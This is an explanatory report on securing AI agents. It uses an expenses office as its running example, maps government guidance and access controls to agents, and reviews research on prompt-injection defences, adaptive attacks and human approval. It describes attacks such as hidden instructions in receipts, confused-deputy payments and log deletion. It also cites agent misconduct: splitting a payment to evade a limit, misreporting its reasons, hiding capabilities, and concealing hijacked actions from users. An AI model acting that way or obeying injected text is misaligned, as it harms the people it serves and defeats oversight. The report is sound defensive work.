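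The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. It is debatable whether the expenses office's task is low-risk and non-sensitive. The office can recover a mistaken $40 payment from the next salary, but its agent also handles employees' bank details. The agencies also suggest considering whether a low-value process needs to exist at all. The office could, for example, pay a flat daily meal allowance and have far fewer receipts to read.

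### A rule for sorting the recommendations

The guide's four main chapters, on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, contain 108 bulleted recommendations. Sorting them takes a rule, because an assessor can confirm that an organisation has installed almost anything, including a filter that catches nothing. Two questions, asked in order, are enough:

1. Can an assessor state in advance a result that must hold every time, whatever text the model produces, and check it from documents, settings or a trial? If so, the recommendation belongs under inspection or test.
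2. If not, does it succeed only when the model obeys what people tell it or has the right aims, or does checking it require knowledge of those aims? If so, it depends on disposition.

The remaining recommendations sometimes work and sometimes fail, so an assessor has to count how often.

| Chapter | Inspection or test | Rate | Disposition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
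| Developing | 14 | 14 | 6 | 34 |
| Deploying | 18 | 3 | 2 | 23 |
| Operating | 25 | 10 | 2 | 37 |
| Total | 69 | 28 | 11 | 108 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Three recommendations about training agents on simulations and staged attacks fall under disposition because they aim to change how the model acts, although a developer would measure the result as a rate. About a dozen of the 69 ask only for a policy, a plan, a review or staff training, and an assessor learns little about the agent by confirming that the document exists. Someone else applying the same rule might move ten or so items, but more than half would still fall under inspection or test.

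The proportions also don't measure how much of the risk each group covers, since a single failure of disposition could do more harm than a dozen missing certificates.

Just over half of the recommendations that an assessor can't verify by inspection or test are in the development chapter, which the agencies address mainly to developers and vendors. An office that rents its agent can't retrain the model or repeat the vendor's internal evaluations, but it can ask for the results, write requirements into the contract, and run its own tests on expense claims.

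### Identity, requests, tools and logs

Identity and privileges are the easiest part of the guide to assess. Of the 16 recommendations under those two headings, 15 belong under inspection or test. (The exception is a system of trust scores that fall when an agent behaves oddly.)

The agencies want every agent to have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and an entry in a trusted registry. Any agent or key missing from the registry should get no access. In the expenses office, an assessor can compare the registry with the agents that are actually running, then try to connect with an unregistered key. The system should refuse the connection regardless of how the model was trained.

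The agencies also recommend checking authorisation at every request. They give the example of a customer support agent that receives broad access at startup and keeps relying on that first decision. After an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, the agent uses sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The agent is also poorly isolated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker reaches those too. An assessor can test whether the system checks every request by withdrawing a permission mid-task. If the next request that needs it still succeeds, the system is relying on an earlier decision.

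The agencies also recommend a list of approved tools and versions, and an assessor can test this by trying to make the agent's account call a tool that isn't on the list. They ask for tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. This requirement would be strange for ordinary software, but an assessor can check it by reading the descriptions.

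The agencies recommend isolating agents in areas where they cannot write to the logs. An assessor can check this by signing in with the agent's credentials and trying to delete a log entry.

All of these checks would give the same result if the office replaced its model with a much worse one, so they are dependable but can't show whether an agent is careful.

### Filters, alarms and red teams

The agencies recommend filters against prompt injection but say only that strong management of inputs "can partially mitigate" many common risks. An assessor therefore needs to know what share of attacks a filter catches and what share of legitimate inputs it blocks. Experiments have measured both for several filters.

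Anomaly detection, which looks for departures from an agent's usual pattern, also needs both numbers. Suppose five of the office's 1,000 monthly claims involve manipulation of the agent. If the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 995, the office gets about 24 alerts a month, of which four are real. A clerk can look into 24 alerts, but an office with 100,000 claims and the same rates would get about 2,400. The agencies add that detectors are usually tuned to normal behaviour, so an attacker who uses a trusted agent's stolen identity may go unnoticed until something clearly abnormal happens.

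The result of red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, depends on the testers as well as the system. One team might spend two days trying forged receipts and get none past the agent, when a better team could have succeeded in an afternoon. An assessor can record who tested the system, what access they had, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. Neither the agencies nor SP 800-53 set a pass mark for any of this.

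### Rules that the agent has to obey

Other recommendations work only if the agent follows its instructions. The agencies advise giving an agent clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. For example, the office might write "Never pay a claim with an illegible receipt" into the agent's instructions. An assessor can confirm that the rule is there, but the agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

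Some of these rules can move into a group that an assessor can check. "Never pay more than $500 without approval" belongs in the reference monitor, so that the limit no longer depends on the agent obeying it. The rule about illegible receipts can't easily move, because something has to judge whether a receipt is legible. The office could give that job to a separate image classifier and measure its errors. The assessor would then at least have an error rate to check instead of having to judge the agent's disposition.

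Goal drift is harder to detect. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. If "objectives" means the written task definition, a simple program can check that nobody has altered the file, and the agencies recommend such integrity checks elsewhere in the guide. But an agent can be given the right task definition and still work towards a different goal, such as clearing the queue as fast as possible, and there is no file recording that goal to compare with the baseline.

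The agencies also recommend flagging discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour. If the expenses agent writes "I will check the receipt against the policy" and then pays without opening the receipt, a monitor could detect the discrepancy by comparing the sentence with the tool calls. If the agent opens the receipt and pays an invalid claim anyway, the monitor has no discrepancy to flag. An agent could also misreport its reasons while always taking the actions it described, and the agencies note that some AI systems have given false information or hidden what they can do.

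Advising agents to stop and call a person in uncertain cases is sensible, but it depends on the agent recognising those cases. The agencies doubt that it will do so reliably, because developers usually train language models to produce text like the material people rate highly, not to detect when a question is beyond their knowledge. The office can set the monitor to call a person for every claim over $300, but it can't write a fixed rule that covers every claim the agent should treat as uncertain.

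### How an agent becomes a confused deputy

In computer security, a deputy is a program that uses its own authority to act for others. It becomes a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to do something they could not do themselves. The agencies' procurement scenario shows how a series of ordinary decisions can lead to this.

An organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to avoid delays, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow and gets payments approved with a few carefully worded requests, without triggering an alert.

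The log of such an attack might include the line "14:02, procurement agent, approved payment 7713, permitted". That line would be accurate, and an assessor who checks the log for completeness, accurate times and protection against tampering will find nothing wrong, because the attacker did not need to alter it. The log records who acted and whether they had permission, but not who caused the action, which an investigator needs to know. According to the agencies, the appearance of legitimacy delays detection.

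If the log also included the text that the agent received from the compromised tool, an investigator could probably find the request that led to payment 7713. Someone would still need a reason to look, and the agencies admit that such logs are very large, repetitive and loosely structured.

An assessor could also have caught much of the problem beforehand. The agent had more access than it needed, which fails AC-6, and nobody repeated the review of its privileges, which fails AC-6(7). The organisation could require each request to identify the requester, and allow only actions that both the requester and the agent have permission to take. The low-risk tool had no right to approve payments, so its request would then have failed even though the agent had that right.

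This last rule works well against some attacks on the expenses office. If an employee emails the agent asking it to approve a colleague's claim, the monitor refuses because the employee has no authority to approve anything. The rule does much less against a forged receipt. Every employee may submit a claim and the agent may pay claims, so the combined permissions allow the payment even though the receipt is false.

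### A patch request that deletes the logs

In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company uses an agent to install software patches on its devices and has given it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere, "and while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

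The agent stayed within its permissions throughout. Its write access to the whole file system included the firewall logs, so the operating system did not block the deletion. Presumably the company's policy barred anyone outside the IT group from ordering the deletion of security logs, but no software enforced that policy. A human technician would probably have found the second half of the request suspicious, or at least asked who wanted it, but the agent carried it out.

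The agencies list this case under behaviour risks, although most of the remedy is configuration. An agent that installs patches doesn't need write access to firewall logs, and once the company removes that access, the deletion fails even if the agent attempts it. The guide also lists checking the identity of the person making a request and holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it, either of which would have been enough to prevent the deletion. An assessor can test all three safeguards by giving the agent the insider's request.

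A subtler request would be harder to stop. The insider could ask the agent to apply the patch but leave the accounts server until Friday because the team is busy, intending to keep the server vulnerable for three more days. People often have good reasons to postpone a restart during patching. A company could let only the IT group schedule patches, which an assessor could again check, but then ordinary staff couldn't ask the agent for a convenient time. If the company wants the agent to weigh such requests on their merits, it is relying on the agent's judgment.

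Organisations can therefore address many concerns about an agent's behaviour by limiting what it can access, and the agencies' two scenarios show the benefit of doing so. Each limit takes away some of the agent's freedom, so limits are least disruptive where the agent never needed that freedom.

### OWASP's list of risks and its control standard

OWASP, the security organisation whose list of agent risks Patil used, ranks the most serious risks in several kinds of software. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025 and linked entries to real incidents. The first entry, agent goal hijacking, covers hidden prompts that make an assistant leak data. The second is tool misuse, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool destructively. The third concerns identity and privilege, including leaked credentials that let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope.

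The order matters for an assessor because organisations can address most of the third risk through access controls and part of the second through tool lists, but the first depends on how often an attacker can change what the agent is trying to do. OWASP's list also consists of dangers, so an organisation can't pass it the way it passes AC-6. It can only show which controls it has against each entry.

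It is uncertain how much of the field the list covers. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents, and OWASP's work on agents came first with 65.3% coverage. Across all 16, the category with the lowest average score was non-determinism, the tendency of agents to act differently in the same situation. The scores warrant some caution because a language model generated the original threats, one certified specialist did the initial review, and the paper also states that no framework covers most of any single category, which seems to conflict with the 65.3% score. The low score for non-determinism is still plausible, since non-determinism is the hardest of these problems to turn into a control.

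According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, when OWASP's project leads updated their separate list for language-model applications in August 2026, they advised developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. The entries on excessive agency and on limiting damage moved up the list.

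OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is closer to engineering. Its founders, including the co-founder of the security company Zenity, launched it in May 2026, and it later joined OWASP's generative AI project. It addresses a problem the expenses office would face if it bought an agent from a vendor. The office wants a reference monitor between the agent and the bank, but the agent runs on the vendor's platform, which may have no place for one.

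Under the Agent Control Standard, a platform provides hooks, which are points where it pauses the agent and submits the next step to outside software. The standard has hooks for receiving input, calling a tool, storing a memory, running code, calling another agent, and moving from planning to action. The outside software, called a guardian, returns "allow", "deny" or "modify". In the expenses office, the guardian could be the monitor that enforces the payment limit.

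The Agent Control Standard also has conformance rules for inventories and tracing. A platform that claims to support inventories must list its components once per session, before the agent handles any content, and tracing must never delay enforcement. An assessor can start a session and check both. The standard was at an early stage when it appeared as a public preview. In the README for that preview, a working agent that supported "deny" and "modify" was deferred to version 3.

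Even a finished version would provide a place for a rule but not the rule itself. The office can test a guardian that applies fixed rules to payment amounts like any other monitor, but if the guardian is another language model that decides whether an email seems appropriate, the office can only measure how often it is right. The founders also want agents to be "traceable", so that an investigator can follow any action back to the reasoning behind it. A trace can preserve the reasoning the agent wrote down, but it can't show that this reasoning led to the payment.

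Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials, usefully argues that the risk of giving an agent access to a service depends on what the agent has already read. Access to a chat service is harmless while the agent posts a meeting summary, but dangerous once it has read a confidential document. Microsoft writes that traditional access control can check only whether a credential may call a resource, and cannot express what the agent has read so far. This describes much software in use fairly, but understates what access-control theory and the control catalogs already cover. A monitor that records what an agent has read can block messages after the agent reads a confidential file, and AC-4, the control on information flow, already gives an assessor grounds to ask for such a monitor.

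### Agent identity and incidents without an attacker

NIST has also started to publish on agent identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post published on 27 October, is the second in a series on how agents identify themselves and receive authority. Blog posts don't change what SP 800-53 requires, but the catalog may need little change here because IA-9 already covers the identification of services, and an agent can hold a certificate as easily as any other program can.

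Organisations seem to lag well behind the catalog in practice. Patil cites a survey of 285 IT and security professionals in which only 23% had a formal strategy for agent identity, and 18% were confident that their existing systems could manage it. Organisations could fix much of this with controls they already know.

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 address a different risk, that the agent itself causes an incident. The agencies define a control incident as one that nobody instructed the agent to cause. In a footnote, they count actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, because an adversary directed them. If hidden text leads the expenses agent to pay a forged claim, that is an ordinary attack. It is a control incident if the agent splits a $700 payment into two of $350 to get round the limit and nobody suggested this, even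 if the claim was valid.

The three agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which an information system is the target. The two can overlap, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's system on its own initiative, but a control incident may involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. They also define a near-miss, which would let the office record that the agent tried to split the payment and the monitor's running total stopped it.

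The definition is sensible, but to apply it an investigator must find out whether anyone instructed the agent, which means searching everything the agent read for an instruction that might be well hidden. A log that holds only tool calls would not be enough to tell an attack from a control incident. NIST's incident-response guidance will probably need to cover such problems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a report from a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists revising that guidance and collecting evidence among the areas for future work.

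The first of the ten practices covers technical controls and has ten items. Eight of them belong under inspection or test by the rule applied to the Five Eyes guide (named for the five countries' intelligence alliance). These eight include limiting access, allowing network connections only to listed addresses, and building a way to stop an agent quickly. Another item, testing the controls with red teams, produces a rate. The remaining item, 1.3, is to give agents instructions that clearly identify the scope of their task and any restrictions.

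Nine of the ten items cite existing security guidance, mostly NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, while item 1.3 cites none. The omission may be an oversight, but it is revealing, because 1.3 is also the only item that relies on the agent's willingness to follow it. SP 800-53 has a rough equivalent for people in PL-4, under which users receive rules of behaviour and acknowledge that they have read and will follow them. An employee's acknowledgment makes it easier to discipline her later, but an office would gain nothing by getting its agent to write that it had read and understood the rules, easy as that would be.

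The three agencies rely little on item 1.3. Under item 1.8, organisations should design their security expecting agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses and configuration mistakes, which means guarding against their own agents as they would against a capable intruder who already has a login.

### Twenty old controls for agents that delegate

Patil's April 2026 mapping of SP 800-53 to delegation, where one agent passes part of its task to another, is a useful test of how far the old controls apply to agents. He left out controls that concern only people or the network, such as permission to enter a building. In his design, 17 of the 20 controls he mapped rely on ordinary software.

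The other three controls depend on Patil's intent check, the only part of the design that gives just probable answers. They are AU-6 (reviewing logs), SI-4 (monitoring the system) and a control on insider threats, which Patil numbers PM-25, although the catalog's insider threat programme is PM-12. All three concern noticing that something has gone wrong when no permission has been broken. The 11 recommendations on disposition in the Five Eyes guide address much the same problem.

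The intent check works in three stages:

1. A filter looks for suspicious words in the description of the delegated task, such as "exfiltrate".
2. A language classifier judges whether the task contradicts the user's original goal.
3. If the classifier reports a contradiction, but the description has no suspicious words and includes harmless ones such as "verify" or "calculate", the system lets the task through.

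Patil added the third stage because the classifier tended to treat any change of topic as a contradiction. The stage cuts false alarms, but an attacker can also learn from it which words to use. A harmful task may not look like a contradiction at all if it is worded plainly enough. Patil gives eight descriptions that fit both a proper purpose and an improper one, including "Cross-reference applicant data with external databases", which could describe a fraud check or unlawful surveillance. The original classifier found no contradiction in any of the eight, and after fine-tuning it still found none in six.

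Patil's example of a disability benefits claim shows what the fixed checks add. An intake agent delegates reading records to a second agent, which tries to send them to an outside address. The system blocks the call because it isn't on the permitted list. The second agent then uses a permitted query to produce a demographic profile of applicants, which the system also blocks because a profile isn't a permitted type of output. But Patil acknowledges that both checks would pass a biased decision labelled as an eligibility result.

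The two fixed checks alone caught all 150 attacks in Patil's benchmark, so the intent check added no detections. This is weak evidence that organisations can do without judging intent, because Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and he built each kind of attack so that some part of the defence could catch it. The benchmark has no attack that uses a permitted call, produces a permitted type of output and comes with an innocent description. Patil accepts that such an attack, for example a forged receipt for $480, would succeed.

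The linked delegation records in Patil's design let an investigator trace any action back to the person who authorised it, but they wouldn't reveal who forged the receipt either. The chain for the forged claim runs from the payment to the agent and on to the finance department. It leaves out the forger because a line of text on a receipt is not a delegation. Patil lists influence that passes between chains without a formal delegation among the problems he has not solved.

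Someone also has to choose how much authority to delegate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that cryptography can stop later agents from widening the permissions they receive, but the choice of those permissions may still depend on a model. If the expenses agent asks a second agent to pay one claim and gives it authority over every claim in the queue, every later check will enforce a scope that is already too wide. The finance department can avoid this by writing the scope for each kind of task itself. That is practical when there are three kinds of task, but much less so when agents invent new ones every day.

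## Experiments on access limits, filters and human approval

Patil tested his design on attacks he had written himself. Other researchers have measured safeguards for agents on shared sets of tasks, and some have offered prizes to anyone who could get past the safeguards. The results depend heavily on whether a safeguard relies on a model's judgement. Fixed rules outside the model have held up well against attacks so far, though they often stop the agent from finishing its work. Filters and special training work well against known attacks but much less well against attackers who adapt to them. Good measurements of human approvers are hard to find.

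### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Many of these experiments use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) or something built on it. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank, and gives an agent 97 tasks to do with simulated tools. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, which is close to what the expenses agent does. An attacker has placed text in the material the agent reads, perhaps to make it send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues paired the tasks with attackers' goals to get 629 test cases.

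After each run, ordinary software inspects the simulated bank or inbox and records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

In 2024 tests, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even with no attack. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in under 25% of cases, and adding a second model to detect attacks reduced the success rate to 8%.

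### Planning without reading the receipts

In 2025 a Google DeepMind team that included Debenedetti published CaMeL, a design that keeps the model that plans the work away from anything an attacker could have written. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), by the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains how it works. In the expenses office, it would handle a claim like this:

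1. A first model, the planner, receives the finance department's request to process the claim. It never receives the claim documents. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs that program line by line.
3. When the program needs a fact from the documents, the interpreter passes them to a second model. This model has no tools and must return the fact in a set format, such as a number.
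4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin. A total that the second model read off a receipt carries the receipt's label, and so does anything calculated from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the call and its labels with a policy that people have set. It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.

The planner's program might look like this:

```
documents = open_claim(claim_number)
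amount = ask_second_model("What is the total?", documents, format=number)
payee = ask_second_model("Who is claiming?", documents, format=employee_id)
if amount <= claim_limit:
    pay(payee, amount)
```

If a receipt contains a hidden instruction to email the payroll file to a stranger, the agent can't follow it, because the program has no step that sends email and the second model can't add one.

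The labels fix a weakness in a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the second model to return a different address, and Willison's design would send the document there. Under CaMeL, the policy can restrict documents to known addresses, and the interpreter prompts the user about any other address.

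*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output, which raises the cost of running it by a similar factor.

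CaMeL's designers excluded some harms from its guarantee. For example, a poisoned document could lead the second model to write a misleading summary that the user acts on, without any tool call breaking the policy. They also demonstrated two ways private information could leak indirectly, such as through whether the program stops with an error.

### A permitted payment to the wrong person

Suppose the office's policy allows any payment of $500 or less to an employee's account. Ana claims $180 for a hotel and attaches an invoice that her colleague Ben forwarded to her. Ben has hidden a line in the invoice that leads the second model to return his employee number instead of hers, so the program pays Ben $180. The interpreter allows the payment because the amount is under the limit, Ben is on the payroll, and the program ran as the planner wrote it.

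*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include some of CaMeL's designers, names the two properties involved. Control flow integrity means that the planner alone fixes which steps can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted material can't manipulate the values passed to those steps. Separating the two models guarantees control flow integrity but not data flow security, which depends on the policy.

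The office's policy could require human approval whenever the payee's identity came from a document, which in the program above would mean every payment. It would be better to take the payee from the login of the person who submitted the claim, so that no model has to work out who is claiming. Ben's trick would then fail, but Ana could still forge the total and be overpaid, because the amount appears only on the receipt.

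Policies are even harder to write for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A tool called "pay" has an obvious meaning, but a click at a certain point might log the user in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out when they adapted CaMeL to such agents. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but could mislead the second model about what was on the screen and steer the agent down one of the plan's existing branches. In one test, the agent mistook an advertisement for a routine cookie notice and clicked it. The team tried adding a check that inspected the web page's code and another that consulted other models, but attackers got past both.

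### The cost in usefulness

Foerster and colleagues' agent plans everything before it looks at the screen, so the plan has to anticipate whatever might appear there. They tested it on OSWorld, a set of realistic tasks in browsers, office programs and other applications. Of 109 tasks that an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 28% on its first attempt and 57% at least once in five attempts. They emphasise the second figure, but it is only useful if someone can recognise which of the five attempts worked.

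CaMeL did far worse in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues noticed that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, so a defence can do well by holding the agent to its first plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning. In each, the agent also comes across a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. They ran 560 test cases with attacks. The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o.

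| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| CaMeL | Fixed plan, with a policy check on each call | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Fixed check of each call, against rules that a model writes and updates | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Initial plan, with a validator that can accept changes | 30% | 27% | 1% |
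| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model treats it with caution | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filter | 60% | 21% | 27% |

With GPT-4o and the three other models in the main comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. An assessor who measured only attack success would give it a perfect score, even though it was little better on these tasks than a monitor that blocks everything.

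The zero probably exaggerates the problem for most offices. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish its work without asking the user to confirm anything, although CaMeL's design relies on a person for cases its policy can't settle. They also chose only tasks that suit CaMeL badly. Many expense claims follow a predictable course, and a planner can include a branch for an illegible receipt. The office would have more trouble with a claim if the employee replied that the hotel had issued a credit note and the accounts team in Lisbon had the details, because the next step would depend on an email the planner never receives.

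Filters also blocked useful work. PIGuard often failed to distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard 2 did well when there was no attack, but when it detects one, it discards the whole document, including the parts the agent needs.

Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent in June 2026. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and what values it may pass to them, and it can be added to an existing agent without rebuilding it. The researchers tested it with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, and ran everything three times.

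| | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

For the last column, they wrote an attack aimed at the model that updates Progent's rules, the only part of the defence that relies on judgement. This attack did no better than the standard one. However, the agent made about 15 times as many language-model calls per task and completed far fewer tasks.

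Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools of this type, but they acknowledge that their test establishes little. It covered one weak model and one hand-written attack, and the wording meant to deceive the rule-writing model may also have made the agent less likely to obey. They point out that researchers have tested most defences of this kind only against existing attacks. This matters more for Progent than for CaMeL's main guarantee. An attacker who can influence Progent's rules doesn't need to break them, whereas CaMeL's guarantee follows from how its parts are connected and holds for any wording as long as the code is correct.

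### What happens when attackers adapt

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares existing and new attacks on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the paper was first released in January 2025, that model was among the most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases in the simulated workspace. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the workspace tasks and tried them on tasks they had not used. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular setting.

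CAISI also looked at five attack goals separately, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each goal. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some goals must have been much harder to achieve than others. An average can therefore hide the figure an office cares about most, such as how often an attacker can get money out.

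*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from extracting harmful answers. The research team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated searches that repeatedly revised an attack based on the results, and also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

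The new attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences that try to keep the model's attention on the user's request had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's stock attacks, but let through more than 95% of the new ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside text, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard, the most resistant, failed 71% of the time. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

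The attackers had advantages that a dishonest employee might lack. For example, the automated search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a lot of computing power. But an employee who submits claims every week also learns which ones get through, and may be able to practise on a copy of a filter that anyone can download.

A fixed test set is misleading because developers build filters with known attacks in mind. Suppose the vendor of the office's receipt filter trains it on 5,000 known attacks, and it then catches 990 of another 1,000 collected from the same sources. That 99% is a fair estimate for next month's attacks only if they resemble the test attacks. But a person who wants $480 can keep changing an attack until one version passes, then send only that one.

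*AutoDojo* (2026) found a milder version of the effect by generating new attacks automatically. When PIGuard protected an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, none of the fixed attacks succeeded in the software-development and shopping tasks, but newly generated attacks succeeded 12% and 13% of the time, respectively.

Nasr and colleagues still regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be most of the attackers an expenses office faces. But they conclude that failing to break a defence in a test never proves it robust.

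### Rates for recent models

Developers have also trained the models themselves to resist prompt injection, and the best models have improved a good deal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

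The participants knew more than most real attackers would, including the agent's conversation so far and exactly which action they had to cause, but each had only one exchange in which to cause it. Successes accumulated at a steady rate throughout, so the participants were apparently not running out of ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once. It adds that attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the reverse. An office that uses a cheaper model could therefore be vulnerable to attacks developed for a better one.

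At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 138 attempts if the attempts were independent. In practice, repeated attempts seem to help less than that. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have given about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. In some scenarios almost every attack apparently fails, which helps an office only if its claims resemble those scenarios.

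Results for the models of 2026 are less consistent. In June, adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's safety documentation for Fable 5. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that OpenAI had documented similar setbacks for GPT-5.5. In September, Anthropic described the next version, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. These tests differ, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest that an office shouldn't assume an upgrade will make its agent safer.

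The organisers have repeated the public competition several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection is also helping to pay for a three-week contest in which people attack agents as companies deploy them. Both should give better evidence than a fixed list of attacks, but they test attacks that take effect quickly. An attacker might instead plant a false note in the expenses agent's memory in March to change how it handles a claim in May. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers research up to April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that persist from one session to another.

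### Human approval

Many of these designs hand the hardest cases to a person. CaMeL prompts the user about an unfamiliar recipient, and the office's manager approves payments above $500. Whether this works depends on how often people approve an agent's requests and how many bad requests they catch. The experiments on CaMeL, Progent, filters and recent models measured neither rate.

In several of these experiments, the researchers removed the person. Li and colleagues instructed their agents not to ask for confirmation, because otherwise the agents kept stopping to ask. Progent's developers simulated a careless user who approved every change to the rules, which is a sensible worst case but doesn't show how careless real users are. Narisetty and colleagues recommend that future tests count how often a defence asks for approval, which would measure the burden on the approver but not the quality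 of the approver's decisions.

CaMeL's designers worry about approval fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests start to approve them all. Willison shares this worry and cites Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was tired and jet-lagged. This is an anecdote about email, but the concern seems reasonable. If the manager reviews 200 payments a month and one is fraudulent, she will usually have approved dozens of legitimate ones in a row before she reaches it.

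The competition gives indirect evidence about what an approver would see. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave no sign of it. In one, the user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The hijacked agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and otherwise reports normally. Dziemian and colleagues note that users could in principle find such an action in the agent's history, but that it is too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. The successful attacks in scenarios that checked the reply are therefore a reason not to rely on a person who reads only what the agent writes. They don't show how often a person would have been fooled, because a program and a language model judged the results.

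The office can avoid part of this problem by having fixed software build the approval screen from the payment request. The manager would see the payee, the account, the amount and the original receipt instead of the agent's description of them. She could still miss a well-forged receipt, but the agent couldn't misreport where the money was going.

A person could also approve a whole plan in advance, which Foerster and colleagues list as an advantage of their design. For AgentDojo's tasks, CaMeL's plans averaged about 52 lines of code with four branches, which a programmer could read in a few minutes. For computer-use tasks, they averaged 213 lines with 40 branches, and a finance manager is unlikely to notice one bad branch among that many.

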